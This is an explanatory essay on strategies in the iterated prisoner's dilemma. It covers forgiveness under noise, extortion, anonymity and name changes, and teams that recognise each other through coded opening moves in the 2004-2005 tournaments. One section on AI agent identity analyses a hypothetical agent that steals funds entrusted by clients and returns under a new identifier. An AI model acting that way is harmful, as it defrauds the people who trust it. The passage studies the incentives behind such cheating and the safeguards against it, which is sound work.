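Generosity scores poorly against partners that keep defecting. Against a constant defector, generous tit for tat earns only two thirds of a point a round, while the defector earns 2.33. An alternator averages 3 against it, as much as a cooperator would, so at g = 1/3 defecting every other round carries no penalty. Generosity is also the wrong response to very frequent errors. When nearly half of all moves go wrong, a partner's last move is almost no guide to its intentions, and constant defection becomes the best reply.

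Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated evolution among strategies that respond, with some randomness, to the partner's last move. Most runs ended in constant defection. When the starting population included a strategy very close to tit for tat, however, defectors spread at first but then ran out of players to exploit, and the few remaining reciprocators recovered. Once the defectors were gone, a strategy close to generous tit for tat replaced tit for tat and stayed in place. Nowak and Sigmund concluded that cooperation needs tit for tat to get started, but that generous tit for tat is more likely to sustain it.

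### Win-stay, lose-shift

Nowak and Sigmund changed their minds after allowing strategies to respond to their own last move as well as their opponent's. The new runs began with players that chose at random, and a small number of randomly generated mutants entered every 100 generations. After ten million generations, 90 percent of the runs had reached steady cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, strategies close to Pavlov (also called win-stay, lose-shift) dominated nearly 92 percent of these cooperative populations. They presented the result in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993).

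The rule is to repeat the last move after earning 5 or 3 points and to change it after earning 1 or 0, so a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones. Suppose A and B both follow this rule and A defects by accident. A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the accident.

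Win-stay, lose-shift also keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading by random drift. If it defects by accident against one of them, it earns 5 points, so it repeats the move and keeps exploiting its partner until another error occurs. Tit for tat would cooperate again on the next move. Errors thus remove the tie in scores that lets unconditional cooperators accumulate among reciprocators, which would make it easier for defectors to invade.

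The strategy does badly against a constant defector. It alternates between cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting, which earns 1, so it averages half a point. The defector averages 3, as much as each of two cooperators earns, so with these payoffs the pure strategy offers no protection against defectors. If it occasionally keeps defecting after mutual defection, the defector's average falls below 3, which helps explain how strategies close to the pure rule but not identical to it could survive in the simulations. Against tit for tat, an accident can also lead to a repeating cycle of 5, 1 and 0 points, an average of 2 for each player.

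The results of these simulations depend on which strategies they include. Bruce Linster ran evolutionary tournaments among all the deterministic strategies that respond to each player's last move, and win-stay, lose-shift did not take over. Grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects for the rest of the match, usually came to make up more than half of the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the difference from Nowak and Sigmund's results mainly to noise, since two grim players cooperate perfectly without errors, but a single accidental defection ends their cooperation for a very long time.

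### Contrite tit for tat

Cooperation can also recover if the player that made the mistake accepts the punishment. Contrite tit for tat does this by tracking whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only if the player is in good standing and its partner is not. The strategy cooperates unless defection is justified.

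If A defects by accident in round 2, it loses its standing. In round 3, B retaliates and A cooperates, which restores A's standing. Because B's defection was justified, A does not retaliate in round 4, and both cooperate. Contrition also removes the flaw in tit for tat's retaliation. B now gains by punishing the accident, since it collects 5 points in round 3 without provoking further retaliation.

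*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, which Robert Boyd published two years after his paper with Lorberbaum, shows how errors can make a strategy stable. If players always have some chance of making a mistake, every possible sequence of moves will occur sooner or later. Strategies that would behave identically without mistakes then behave differently, which removes some of the ties in payoff that let neutral newcomers spread by drift. A pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence. Boyd found that a modified tit for tat could meet this requirement, but so could unconditional defection. Mistakes can therefore make a cooperative population stable without making a population of defectors more likely to become cooperative.

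Contrition works only if a player can tell that it has made a mistake. Au and Nau point out that it is less useful in a tournament where programs cannot tell whether noise has altered their own moves. It also fails when a player misperceives the other's move. If B wrongly records a defection by A, B retaliates and counts this as justified. A has a record of its own cooperation, so it counts B's defection as unjustified and retaliates. B counts that as a new offence, and the two take turns defecting, as ordinary tit-for-tat players would. A contrite player also cannot prevent this cycle when an ordinary tit-for-tat partner defects by accident, because the partner copies the contrite player's justified retaliation.

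### Telling an accident from a change of policy

Generous tit for tat forgives some defections, whether or not they were accidental. Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy (DBS) uses the partner's earlier behaviour to estimate whether a defection was an accident. DBS typically came first in the noisy tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues.

DBS models its partner with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the last round. Each rule gives the probability that the partner will cooperate next. The model starts as tit for tat. If the partner has responded to an outcome with the same move the last few times it occurred, DBS makes that response a firm rule. For outcomes without a firm rule, it estimates the probability of cooperation, giving more weight to recent rounds. It then searches ahead for the moves that would earn it the most points if the model were correct.

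Suppose a partner has regularly cooperated after rounds of mutual cooperation, and DBS has learned this as a rule. If the partner then defects after such a round, DBS counts one violation but keeps playing as if the rule still held, so it does not retaliate. If the partner cooperates the next time the same situation arises, the count returns to zero and the defection has no further effect. If violations continue until the count passes a threshold, DBS treats them as a change of policy and starts learning new rules. The version that scored best used a threshold of 4.

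A running average of the partner's behaviour would not work as well, because accidental errors can occur close together. Au and Nau calculate that with a 10 percent error rate, a partner has an 84 percent chance of making errors in two consecutive rounds at some point in a 200-round match, and a 16 percent chance of making three in a row. A few such errors can shift a recent average enough to end cooperation, which is hard to restore.

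DBS competed in the noisy category of a 2005 competition that marked the anniversary of Axelrod's work. The 165 programs played 200-round matches in five round-robin runs, and each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping. The best version, DBSz, came third with 408.0 points a match. The two programs ahead of it, with 433.8 and 414.1, each had 19 teammates that gave up points to help it. Seven of the nine versions of DBS finished in the top ten. The last two columns of the table cover matches against the 105 programs that did not belong to such teams. They show how often each program's rounds ended in mutual cooperation, and how often it cooperated while its partner defected.

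| Program | Rank | Points per match | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSz | 3 | 408.0 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit for two tats | 30 | 388.4 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit for tat | 33 | 388.2 | 33% | 20% |

DBSz cooperated about as successfully as tit for two tats did, but its partners exploited it less often. The full breakdown of outcomes implies average scores against these programs of roughly 2.46 points a round for DBSz, 2.34 for tit for two tats and 2.26 for tit for tat. Tit for tat's score is almost exactly what two noisy tit-for-tat players would average against each other, although here it played many kinds of program.

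Au, the designer of DBS, had entered twenty programs, which might have helped each other. In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (2006), he recalculated the scores without most of them. Many of DBSz's match scores still clustered around 530 points, close to the 540 he expected from unbroken cooperation with a partner that briefly retaliates after each accident. When he instead removed helpers from the competing teams, DBSz ranked first on average once each team had lost at least nine.

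DBS works best against partners with regular habits, because a partner that often chooses at random gives it few firm rules to rely on. Its patience also makes it vulnerable to what Au and Nau call a "hypocrite", which plays tit for tat most of the time but occasionally defects without provocation. If the hypocrite returns to tit for tat soon enough, DBS cannot distinguish its defections from noise.

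### Extortion and generosity

DBS and the other repairs are meant to keep cooperation going, while the zero-determinant strategies in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament are meant to tie the two players' scores together over a long match. A zero-determinant strategy needs only the result of the last round, and a partner gains nothing against it by remembering more. Tit for tat is a simple case, since it gives both players the same average score. Other versions can fix the partner's average at a chosen value, such as 2 points a round, whatever the partner does.

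An extortionate version ensures that its own gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is a fixed multiple of its partner's gain. If the multiple is 2, the extortioner's average rises by a full point when the partner's rises by half a point. The partner's best reply is to cooperate unconditionally. Both players then cooperate in three quarters of the rounds and the extortioner alone defects in the rest, so it averages 3.5 points and the partner averages 2.25. The partner can refuse by always defecting, but then both averages fall towards 1.

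When two extortioners of this kind meet, both score 1 point a round, because each one's gain above 1 must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. An extortioner and tit for tat also score 1 point each, because their gains must be equal even though one must be twice the other. Extortion therefore gains points only against partners that keep cooperating for the smaller share, and as extortioners become more common in a population, they meet each other more often.

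Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated this and found that evolving populations of more than about ten players spent almost no time near extortionate strategies. Extortion did better in very small populations, where lowering a rival's score is worth nearly as much as raising one's own. Extortion could also help cooperation get started. Extortioners can drift into a population of constant defectors, because both earn 1 point a round there. Win-stay, lose-shift, which could not have displaced the defectors by itself, can then spread.

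A generous version measures both scores from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 instead. If the pair falls short of full cooperation, the generous player loses twice as much relative to that payoff as its partner does. Two copies earn 3 points each, so the strategy does not lower its own score as it spreads. In Stewart and Plotkin's tournament of nineteen strategies, a generous version had the highest total score, although it won fewer matches than almost any other entrant. An extortionate version won the second-highest number of matches but had the second-lowest score.

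## Recognising a partner met before: anonymity and changed names

The strategies described so far all depend on recognising the partner, which Axelrod's rules guaranteed. The biologist Robert Trivers introduced the theory of reciprocal altruism in 1971, arguing that natural selection can favour helping an unrelated individual that is likely to return the help later. An animal that cannot tell its partners apart cannot withhold help from those that never return it, so those partners benefit at its expense.

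According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism*, reciprocity may evolve without individual recognition if an animal has only one partner, or a few, in its life. But a player that meets many partners in turn has to match each one to the right record.

### When recognition sometimes fails

Suppose that everyone plays tit for tat, that any two players who have met will meet again with probability w, and that each time they do, a player recognises the other with probability q. A player that fails to recognise the other treats it as a newcomer and cooperates. This doesn't hurt two tit-for-tat players, since they would have cooperated anyway, but a defector gets 5 points instead of 1 each time the other player fails to recognise it.

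The earlier calculation needs only a small change to allow for this (the result is simple arithmetic, not a published finding). A constant defector earns T at the first meeting and an average of qP + (1 − q)T at each later one. It does no better than the natives if

wq ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 1/2. Imperfect recognition helps an alternator only at the meetings where it cooperates, when it earns S if its partner recognises it and R if not. It does no better than the natives if wq ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Both conditions are the original ones with wq in place of w.

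The table gives each strategy's expected total against tit-for-tat players at w = 0.95, which means 20 meetings on average.

| q | wq | Steady cooperation | Constant defection | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 60 | 24.0 | 51.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 60 | 39.2 | 57.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 60 | 54.4 | 63.0 |

Tit for tat here still resists both constant defection and alternation when the probability of recognising a partner, q, is 0.8. At q = 0.6 it resists constant defection but not alternation, and below about 0.53 it resists neither. Twenty meetings at q = 0.6 deter a defector no better than two or three meetings with perfect recognition.

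A player could protect itself by defecting against anyone it does not recognise. But two such players would defect at their first meeting and then copy each other's defection, so they would never start cooperating.

### Contagious punishment

If nobody recognises anybody, q is zero and a defector faces no retaliation from the players it has cheated, though it may still face retaliation from others. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. In the usual version, which economists call contagious punishment, each player cooperates until a partner defects against it, and from then on defects against everyone. The victim cannot find the player who cheated it, but the victim's defections start a chain that eventually reaches that player.

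Defection spreads slowly at first. If 100 players form new random pairs every round and one begins to defect, two are defecting after the first round, the culprit and its victim. The number then roughly doubles each round, to about 4, 8, 15 and 28, and reaches about 93 after eight rounds. The culprit therefore exploits cooperators in most of its first six or seven rounds, and its later losses outweigh these gains only if the chance of another round is about 90 percent or more. In a population of 10,000, the spread takes about seven rounds longer and the required chance rises to about 95 percent. A tit-for-tat player that recognises its partner needs only a 50 percent chance of another round to deter the same constant defector.

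The victims must also be willing to defect against their later partners. A player that has just met a defector can slow the collapse by continuing to cooperate, and may prefer to do so if the collapse would greatly reduce its own payoff. The economist Glenn Ellison dealt with this by making the punishment milder. In his 1994 model, all the players observe the same random signal, and at certain values of it they return to cooperation together. He then showed that cooperation is possible without the signal, and that it survives if mistakes are rare enough.

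How rare mistakes have to be depends on the size of the population. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* points out that Kandori's model leaves out mistakes. In the unforgiving version, a single accidental defection eventually ends all cooperation. Ellison's result holds for a population of fixed size as the error rate falls towards zero. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) report that cooperation among anonymous players disappears if the error rate instead stays fixed and the population grows. If a hundred players each make one mistake in 10,000 moves, there is one accident every hundred rounds. With ten thousand players who each make one mistake in 1,000 moves, there are ten accidents every round, and a punishment that starts after any defection would hardly ever stop.

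Contagious punishment shows that cooperation among strangers is possible in principle, but it is a poor model for large, open communities. It also mostly punishes people who have done nothing wrong.

### When players can change their names

A player that can change its name chooses when recognition fails, whereas the calculation with q assumed that it fails at random. The player can defect against tit for tat, take a new name and receive the opening cooperation again, earning 5 points every round. At w = 0.95 its expected total is 100 points, compared with 60 for steady cooperation. It could also change its name only after defecting, so others might recognise it most of the time and still never punish it.

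Friedman and Resnick studied this problem with online communities in mind. In their model, a large population forms random pairs every round. A fixed share of the players leaves after each round, and the same number of newcomers replaces them. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point, and mutual defection earns 0. If only one player defects, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name, but anyone can take a new name at no cost, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

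Cooperation is easy to sustain if names are permanent. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly in the last round, and defect for one round against anyone who did not. This rule fails if players can change names freely, because a defector can return as a newcomer. A harsher rule, under which everyone defects forever once anybody has defected, would deter name changes, but a single mistake or malicious player would then end cooperation for everyone.

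Under the rule that survives, newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them some of the time. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two established players in good standing. Anyone who breaks the rule has to start again as a newcomer.

The payoffs determine how much mistreatment of newcomers is necessary. If a tenth of the players leave each round and mistakes are very rare, an established player who defects against another gains 1 point but has a 90 percent chance of playing the next round as a newcomer. If it then meets an established player, it loses 2 points whenever that player defects. If it meets another newcomer, it misses the 1 point an established player could have gained by exploiting that newcomer. These losses cancel the gain if established players defect against newcomers about 58 percent of the time.

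Honest newcomers are exploited at first, just as cheats with new names are. They recover some of the lost points later by exploiting other newcomers, but when a tenth of the players leave each round, each player still loses on average about half a point, or 5 percent, of the ten points it would have earned from uninterrupted cooperation. Distrust of newcomers lowers scores more when turnover is higher, and the loss reaches about 11 percent when a fifth of the players leave each round.

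Friedman and Resnick give examples of such dues. Among people who traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without an established reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate. In another example, a support group for parents of premature babies discovered that a member had invented her story, and began checking that people really were such parents. The suspicion put some newcomers off.

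Friedman and Resnick proved that no rule, even one kinder to newcomers, can do much better when the population is large relative to the error rate. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers, or one of them will defect and come back under a new name. Letting established players exploit newcomers creates this difference with the smallest loss of total points. Each such defection gives the established player 1 more point and the newcomer 2 fewer, so the pair loses 1 point in total. If newcomers had to play for low stakes among themselves instead, they would lose points that nobody gained. Waiving the dues after a round without defections hardly helps, because a large population almost never has such a round.

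The proof assumes that players meet at random and that the public record is accurate, so it doesn't cover players who choose their partners or false reports about what someone did. Within those limits, it gives a strong reason to expect that players who can change names freely will treat strangers badly, even if they would all prefer not to.

### Entry fees and permanent pseudonyms

An explicit entry fee discourages players from changing names, as mistreating newcomers does. A player who changes its name has to pay again, so others can safely trust newcomers. If the organisers share the fees among existing players, the players as a group lose nothing.

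The objection to an entry fee is that no single amount suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which a tenth of players leave each round and some wealthy players value money at a hundredth of what it is worth to the others. The fee would have to be about 111 to outweigh the 1 point a wealthy player gains by defecting, but a poorer player can expect only about 10 points from its whole stay, so it would never join. Sharing out the fees also gives people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and those who expect to leave soon cannot recover what they paid.

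Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one pseudonym for each community. Members cooperate with newcomers who hold such a pseudonym and defect against anyone using an ordinary name. Players can commit to one name without revealing who they are, which makes full cooperation possible again, apart from mistakes.

A blind signature lets the intermediary certify a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals the letter in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then also signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter. The applicant then removes the letter and shows it to the other members.

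This arrangement still depends on reliable proof of each applicant's identity, and someone who can borrow other people's identities can get several pseudonyms. Privacy is the harder problem, because a pseudonym that covers many activities makes people more accountable by carrying a bad record from one activity to the others, but it also connects activities that they may want to keep apart. A pseudonym that covers only one support group protects its members better, but the next group learns nothing about them from it.

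### Agents that can be copied, restarted and renamed

Software agents can lose all memory of their partners or split into several copies, which rarely happens to people. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent's underlying model from an instance, which is that model running for a particular user with its own tools, memory and history of interactions. Two instances of one model can behave differently, so recognising the model is not enough to identify the partner.

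An agent restarted without its memory no longer knows its partners' names and cannot reciprocate what they did, though they may know its name. *Synergy* (2026), which describes an agent for open networks, makes the more general point that without a lasting identity, every interaction starts from zero. In the terms used above, q is zero, and repeated meetings no longer give a self-interested partner a reason to cooperate.

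Storing each agent's name and record would help other agents remember past partners, but not recognise one that returns under a new name. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier to which clients can attach feedback. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) call this identifier a protocol identity and distinguish it from an economic identity, which would tie the agent to a person or company that bears the consequences of its conduct. Without that tie, an operator can abandon an identifier with a bad record and create another.

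In Friedman and Resnick's model, cheating always gains the same amount. Gatta and colleagues let the gain grow with the agent's reputation, because clients entrust more to an agent with a good record. Suppose that an agent charges a 5 percent fee for honest work, can steal everything clients entrust to it, and has to spend $95 to return under a new name. Once it handles more than $100 at a time, stealing brings in more immediately than honest work does. The prospect of losing future income may still keep the agent honest, but this deterrent is weaker if the agent can quickly build a good record under the new name. A client who relies on the record alone could therefore lose most by trusting the best-rated agents.

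Gatta and colleagues examine a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. At $1,000, the agent in this example would have to deposit about $855 to remove the immediate gain from stealing, even if tying up the money cost it nothing. A smaller deposit could be enough if the agent values its future income. As with entry fees, the objection is that honest agents also have to tie up money, and the cost may drive some out or reduce their effort.

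The closest equivalent of a once-in-a-lifetime identifier is what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, which verifies a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, and a trusted intermediary could hold it. For repeated play, each person or company would have to be limited to one identifier for all its agents. If every new agent could have its own, an operator could get another identifier by copying an agent.

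A shared identifier has a drawback too, because one badly behaved copy would damage the record of all the others, including well-behaved copies that serve different users. A separate record for each copy would be fairer, provided partners could also see which copies had the same operator and treat a new copy with suspicion if its predecessors had cheated.

None of this is ready for general use. Chan and colleagues note that agents have no system for authenticating one another comparable to the logins people use, and that labels on their output can be removed. They also note that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) adds that researchers have not fully solved how to link a user, an agent's code and responsibility for its actions in a way that others can check.

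An agent gains little from reliably recognising a partner if it does not take repeated meetings into account, and some language models apparently do not. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with several small open-source models, playing either with a fixed partner or with changing partners. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed. The result may not hold for larger models.

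## Team members that recognise each other by their opening moves

A permanent name lets players recognise someone they have met before. Team members can recognise each other without names, even the first time they meet, if they have agreed in advance on their opening moves.

Teams of this kind did well in two competitions that Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. A book about the competitions, *The Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2007), dates them to July 2004 and April 2005. The organisers added noise to some leagues and let researchers enter several programs each. A group from the University of Southampton entered teams of programs, and one of its programs won the noisy league both times.

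### A leader and its helpers

*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the Southampton design. Each program starts every match with a code, a set sequence of moves that it plays whatever its partner does. The team's ordinary members share one code and its leader has another. Each program then compares its partner's opening moves with the two codes and chooses how to play the rest of the match.

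| | Partner played the members' code | Partner played the leader's code | Partner played neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | always cooperates | always cooperates | always defects |
| Leader | always defects | always cooperates | cooperates twice, then plays tit for tat |

After the code, the leader earns 5 points a round against each ordinary member, and the member earns nothing. Ordinary members also defect against every outsider, which lowers the scores of the leader's rivals. Each program also plays a copy of itself, so the leader cooperates with any opponent that opens with the leader's own code.

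The Southampton group was not the first to sacrifice some programs to help another. Wolfgang Slany had entered a group of this kind in a competition in 1988, and in the 1990s Delahaye and Mathieu described "slave" programs that defected for fifty moves and then cooperated for the rest of the match. Players in their tournament could leave a match early, and most did so before the fifty moves were up, but the "master" program stayed and exploited the slaves. The Southampton group's main addition was a way for team members to recognise each other even when some of their moves go wrong.

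### How long the code should be

Rogers and colleagues tested teams of two to five programs, each with a leader, against 18 competitors that included tit for tat, constant defection and several more elaborate strategies. Matches lasted 200 rounds. The group tried codes of 1 to 16 moves and ran 1,000 tournaments. They then divided the leader's score by that of an ordinary tit-for-tat player in the same field. Since the leader plays tit for tat against outsiders, this ratio shows how much the leader gains from having a team.

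The best code had about seven moves without noise and three when each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping. Neither length depended on the size of the team or the number of competitors. A longer code leaves the leader fewer rounds to exploit its helpers, while a shorter one is easier for an outsider to match by accident. With noise, each extra move is also another chance for an error.

An outsider that moves at random matches one of the two codes with probability 2/2ᴸ, where L is the number of moves in each code. Two members recognise each other only if both play their codes without error. With 10 percent noise, the probability of this is 0.9²ᴸ.

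| Moves in the code | Random outsider matches either code | Two members recognise each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 81% |
| 3 | 25% | 53% |
| 5 | 6% | 35% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 23% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 19% |

With eight moves, a random outsider has a 1 in 256 chance of matching a particular code. A team member plays its own code correctly only 43 percent of the time, and both members do so in only 19 percent of matches. In another 49 percent, exactly one member plays its code correctly. One ordinary member then cooperates while its teammate takes it for an outsider and defects.

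### Codes that survive errors

Rogers and colleagues borrowed error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over unreliable lines. Such a code uses only sequences that differ from one another in several places. The Hamming code they tried has 16 sequences of seven moves, any two of which differ in at least three places. If one move goes wrong, the result is still closer to the intended sequence than to any other in the code, so the partner can work out what the sender meant to play. A longer code, called BCH, has 32 sequences of fifteen moves and can correct three errors.

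The table shows how the codes performed at 10 percent noise. The last column gives the score of a five-member team's leader divided by tit for tat's score.

| Code | Moves | Random outsider passes as a member or leader | Two members recognise each other | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 25% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Hamming | 7 | 12.5% | 72% | 1.18 |
| Two Hamming codes in a row | 14 | 0.8% | 53% | 1.16 |
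| BCH | 15 | 6% | 89% | 1.22 |

The BCH code gave the best results even though it takes fifteen rounds. Without error correction, two members would recognise each other only 4 percent of the time with a code of that length. Two Hamming codes in a row excluded outsiders most effectively, but two errors in the same half prevented recognition.

When a team of five used the BCH code, its leader averaged 2.57 points a round, its ordinary members 2.29, and the best outsider 2.22. Without a team, tit for tat had come sixth in the same field of 18. The next table shows how often one of the team's programs won the tournament.

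| Team size | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 86% | 69% |
| 4 | 83% | 92% | 87% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% | 93% |

For a team of two, the text of the paper gives 3.4 percent without noise and 70.2 percent at the highest noise level, which contradicts its table. In both sets of figures, a small team did better with noise than without.

Noise helps the team because its members do not have to retaliate to keep cooperation going. Two members that have recognised each other ignore accidental defections and average 2.89 points a round at 10 percent noise, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players in a long match. Defecting against outsiders also loses the members fewer points, since noise disrupts cooperation with outsiders anyway. In the test field of 18, constant defection came fifteenth without noise and fifth with it, just ahead of tit for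 tat.

### What happened in 2004 and 2005

The 2004 competition had 223 entries, according to Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* and a news report from the time, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*. The news report says 60 of them came from Southampton, but Rogers and colleagues write that they entered four teams of 28, or 112 programs, and Slany and Kienreich also found 112 in the results. By that count, Southampton programs made up just over half the field.

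In the league without noise, Southampton programs took the first three places. The winner scored 117,057 points and the best outsider, grim trigger, scored 100,611. Grim trigger probably ranked high because so many Southampton entries defected against every outsider. Against such opponents, a program that stops cooperating after one defection loses less than one that keeps trying to restore cooperation.

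For 2005, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, but more researchers entered teams. In the league without noise, programs from three teams finished in the top four. Slany and Kienreich's "Godfather", which had helpers called "Hitmen", won that league. In the noisy league, where DBS came third, the Southampton leader won by 5 percent using the fifteen-move code. Rogers and colleagues attribute this win to error correction, since the other teams did much worse with noise than without it.

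### Whether the wins count against tit for tat

Southampton's winning leader played tit for tat against outsiders, and it scored more than an ordinary tit-for-tat player because it had helpers. Its win therefore does not show that another way of playing against strangers is better. The University of Southampton (2004) announced this first win as a solution that lets computer agents collude instead of competing, and said that it beat tit for tat. According to Princeton CITP's *Tit for Tat*, news stories reported that tit for tat had lost its place as the best strategy.

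In a comment on Crooked Timber's *Iterated PD* (2004), one reader objected that the Southampton group had exploited being able to enter extra programs without using up resources. He rejected a comparison with soldiers and religious martyrs, who use up significant resources before they die.

Slany and Kienreich answer the charge of cheating by pointing out that the organisers had explicitly allowed cooperating programs. They concede that such communication departs from the original idea of the game, but argue that people often treat others according to their relationship with them, and that cartels and secret societies are worth modelling too. Both points are fair, but the objection still matters when interpreting the scores, because they depend partly on how many helpers an entrant can supply.

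Slany and Kienreich's formulas show that enough helpers can make up for a leader's poor play. Suppose the best individual program averages 3 points a round, and a leader averages 2.5 against programs outside its team. If the leader earns 5 points a round from each helper, it finishes ahead once helpers make up more than 20 percent of the field. If the helpers also defect against outsiders, holding rivals to 1 point a round in those matches, about 11 percent is enough.

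They had tried to enter 11,110 helpers for another leader, the "Emperor", in 2004, but the organisers admitted only one. They estimated that even 100 more helpers would have doubled the Godfather's score and put it well ahead of the Southampton team.

The 2005 competition also had a league that allowed only one program per team. Slany and Kienreich's OmegaTitForTat, a version of tit for tat that can escape cycles of retaliation and give up on erratic partners, scored within 1.2 percent of the winner in that league of 50 programs. This result is better evidence about individual play than results from leagues where teams could enter several programs, and it suggests that reciprocity was still a strong approach.

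### Teams in disguise

A limit on entries works only if organisers can tell which programs belong to the same team. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich entered part of a disguised team under the name Constantin Ionescu, an invented student in Romania, and put a few spelling mistakes in his email to make it more convincing. The organisers apparently did not notice. In 2005, a program from the disguised team came fifth in the league without noise.

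Organisers can also suspect collusion that may not exist. In the single-entry league, two programs near the bottom kept cooperating while the winner, APavlov, defected against them. Slany and Kienreich at first suspected a secret team, but then found that the two programs behaved the same way towards OmegaTitForTat, which had no helpers in that league. They concluded that the moves APavlov and OmegaTitForTat used to repair cooperation had probably triggered a weakness in the two programs by accident.

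They also offer a proof that no general method can detect collusion. In their simplified version of the problem, two deterministic programs each print a list of cooperations and defections, and an investigator can read their code. The investigator must determine whether, after a given number of moves, one program will print a run of defections while the other prints a run of cooperations, as a leader and its helper would.

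The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish running. For any program M, the proof constructs a second program that runs M and prints the string of defections only if M finishes. It pairs this second program with one that prints only cooperations. A method that could always recognise the pattern would also reveal whether M finishes, so no such method exists.

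The proof does not cover everything a tournament organiser needs to know, because its programs do not respond to each other's moves and may run forever. Tournament programs have to choose each move in a reasonable time, and their matches end, so an organiser can run a match between two deterministic programs and see whether one exploits the other.

The organiser cannot tell from the moves whether the entrants agreed to collude. A program that always defects and one that always cooperates together fit the definition of collusion perfectly, even if the people who wrote them have never heard of each other. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that formal methods alone cannot settle what counts as collusion. Their mistaken suspicion of APavlov is therefore more relevant to tournament organisers than the proof is.

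### Whether sacrifice survives selection

Removing low-scoring programs during the competition can also limit teams, because a leader then loses the helpers it exploits. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) states that helpers of the Southampton kind quickly die out under evolution. Rogers and colleagues accept that this can happen without noise, but found that at 10 percent noise their ordinary members scored well enough to avoid early removal.

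In tests with a team of five programs, a program from the team took over in 94 percent of competitions when high-scoring programs received more copies in each new generation. When the program with the lowest total score so far was removed after each tournament, the team won every time. When removal depended only on scores in the latest tournament, the team won 55 percent of the time, because luck played a larger part. The next most successful program won 20 percent of the time under that rule.

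Li and colleagues found another way for sacrifice to survive. Their programs occupy squares on a grid and play only their immediate neighbours. After each generation, each square goes to the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. All the programs on the team start as leaders, but each leader has a 70 percent chance of becoming a helper each generation. Successful leaders therefore keep producing new helpers to replace those that die out.

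When the team started with 20 percent of a 200-by-200 grid, it displaced each of six strategies in separate simulations, including tit for tat and constant defection. Against tit for tat, it lost ground at first and recovered only after its members had formed clusters. A leader on the straight edge of a cluster has five neighbours from its own team. If at least four of them are helpers and matches last 50 rounds, the leader outscores every tit-for-tat player nearby and spreads into their squares. This result depends on the highest scorer taking the whole square, which makes it worthwhile to sacrifice several programs for one very high score.

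### Recognition that nobody designed

People chose the codes for the teams described so far. Knight and colleagues found that a search algorithm could produce codes by itself. They were studying the Moran process, in which a strategy spreads through a small population by copying.

Researchers trained three finite state machines, programs that switch between a limited number of internal states. During training, copies of a candidate machine filled half of a small population, and copies of one of about 150 opponents filled the other half. The algorithm repeatedly changed the machines and favoured those most likely to take over the population. It did not reward machines for recognising copies of themselves, but two of the three learned to do so.

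One machine opens with two cooperations and a defection, and the other with a cooperation and two defections. Each then cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against almost everyone else. An opening used as a code needs at least one defection, because many ordinary programs also open by cooperating. Defecting in the first round is riskier than defecting later, because some opponents retaliate for the rest of the match.

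Knight and colleagues then tested the machines alongside the study's other strategies, starting each strategy with one player, half the population, or all but one player. In a population of 14, a strategy with no advantage that starts with 13 players would take over in 92.9 percent of runs. The two machines did so in 99.7 and 99.5 percent of runs on average. Only Collective Strategy, which uses a similar code designed by a person, did better.

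The same machines did worse as invaders, ranking 46th and 30th when each started as a lone player among 13 others. The best invader, a machine trained for high tournament scores, took over the population 21 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a strategy with no advantage. A lone newcomer has no copies to recognise, and its opening defection can make the other players stop cooperating with it.

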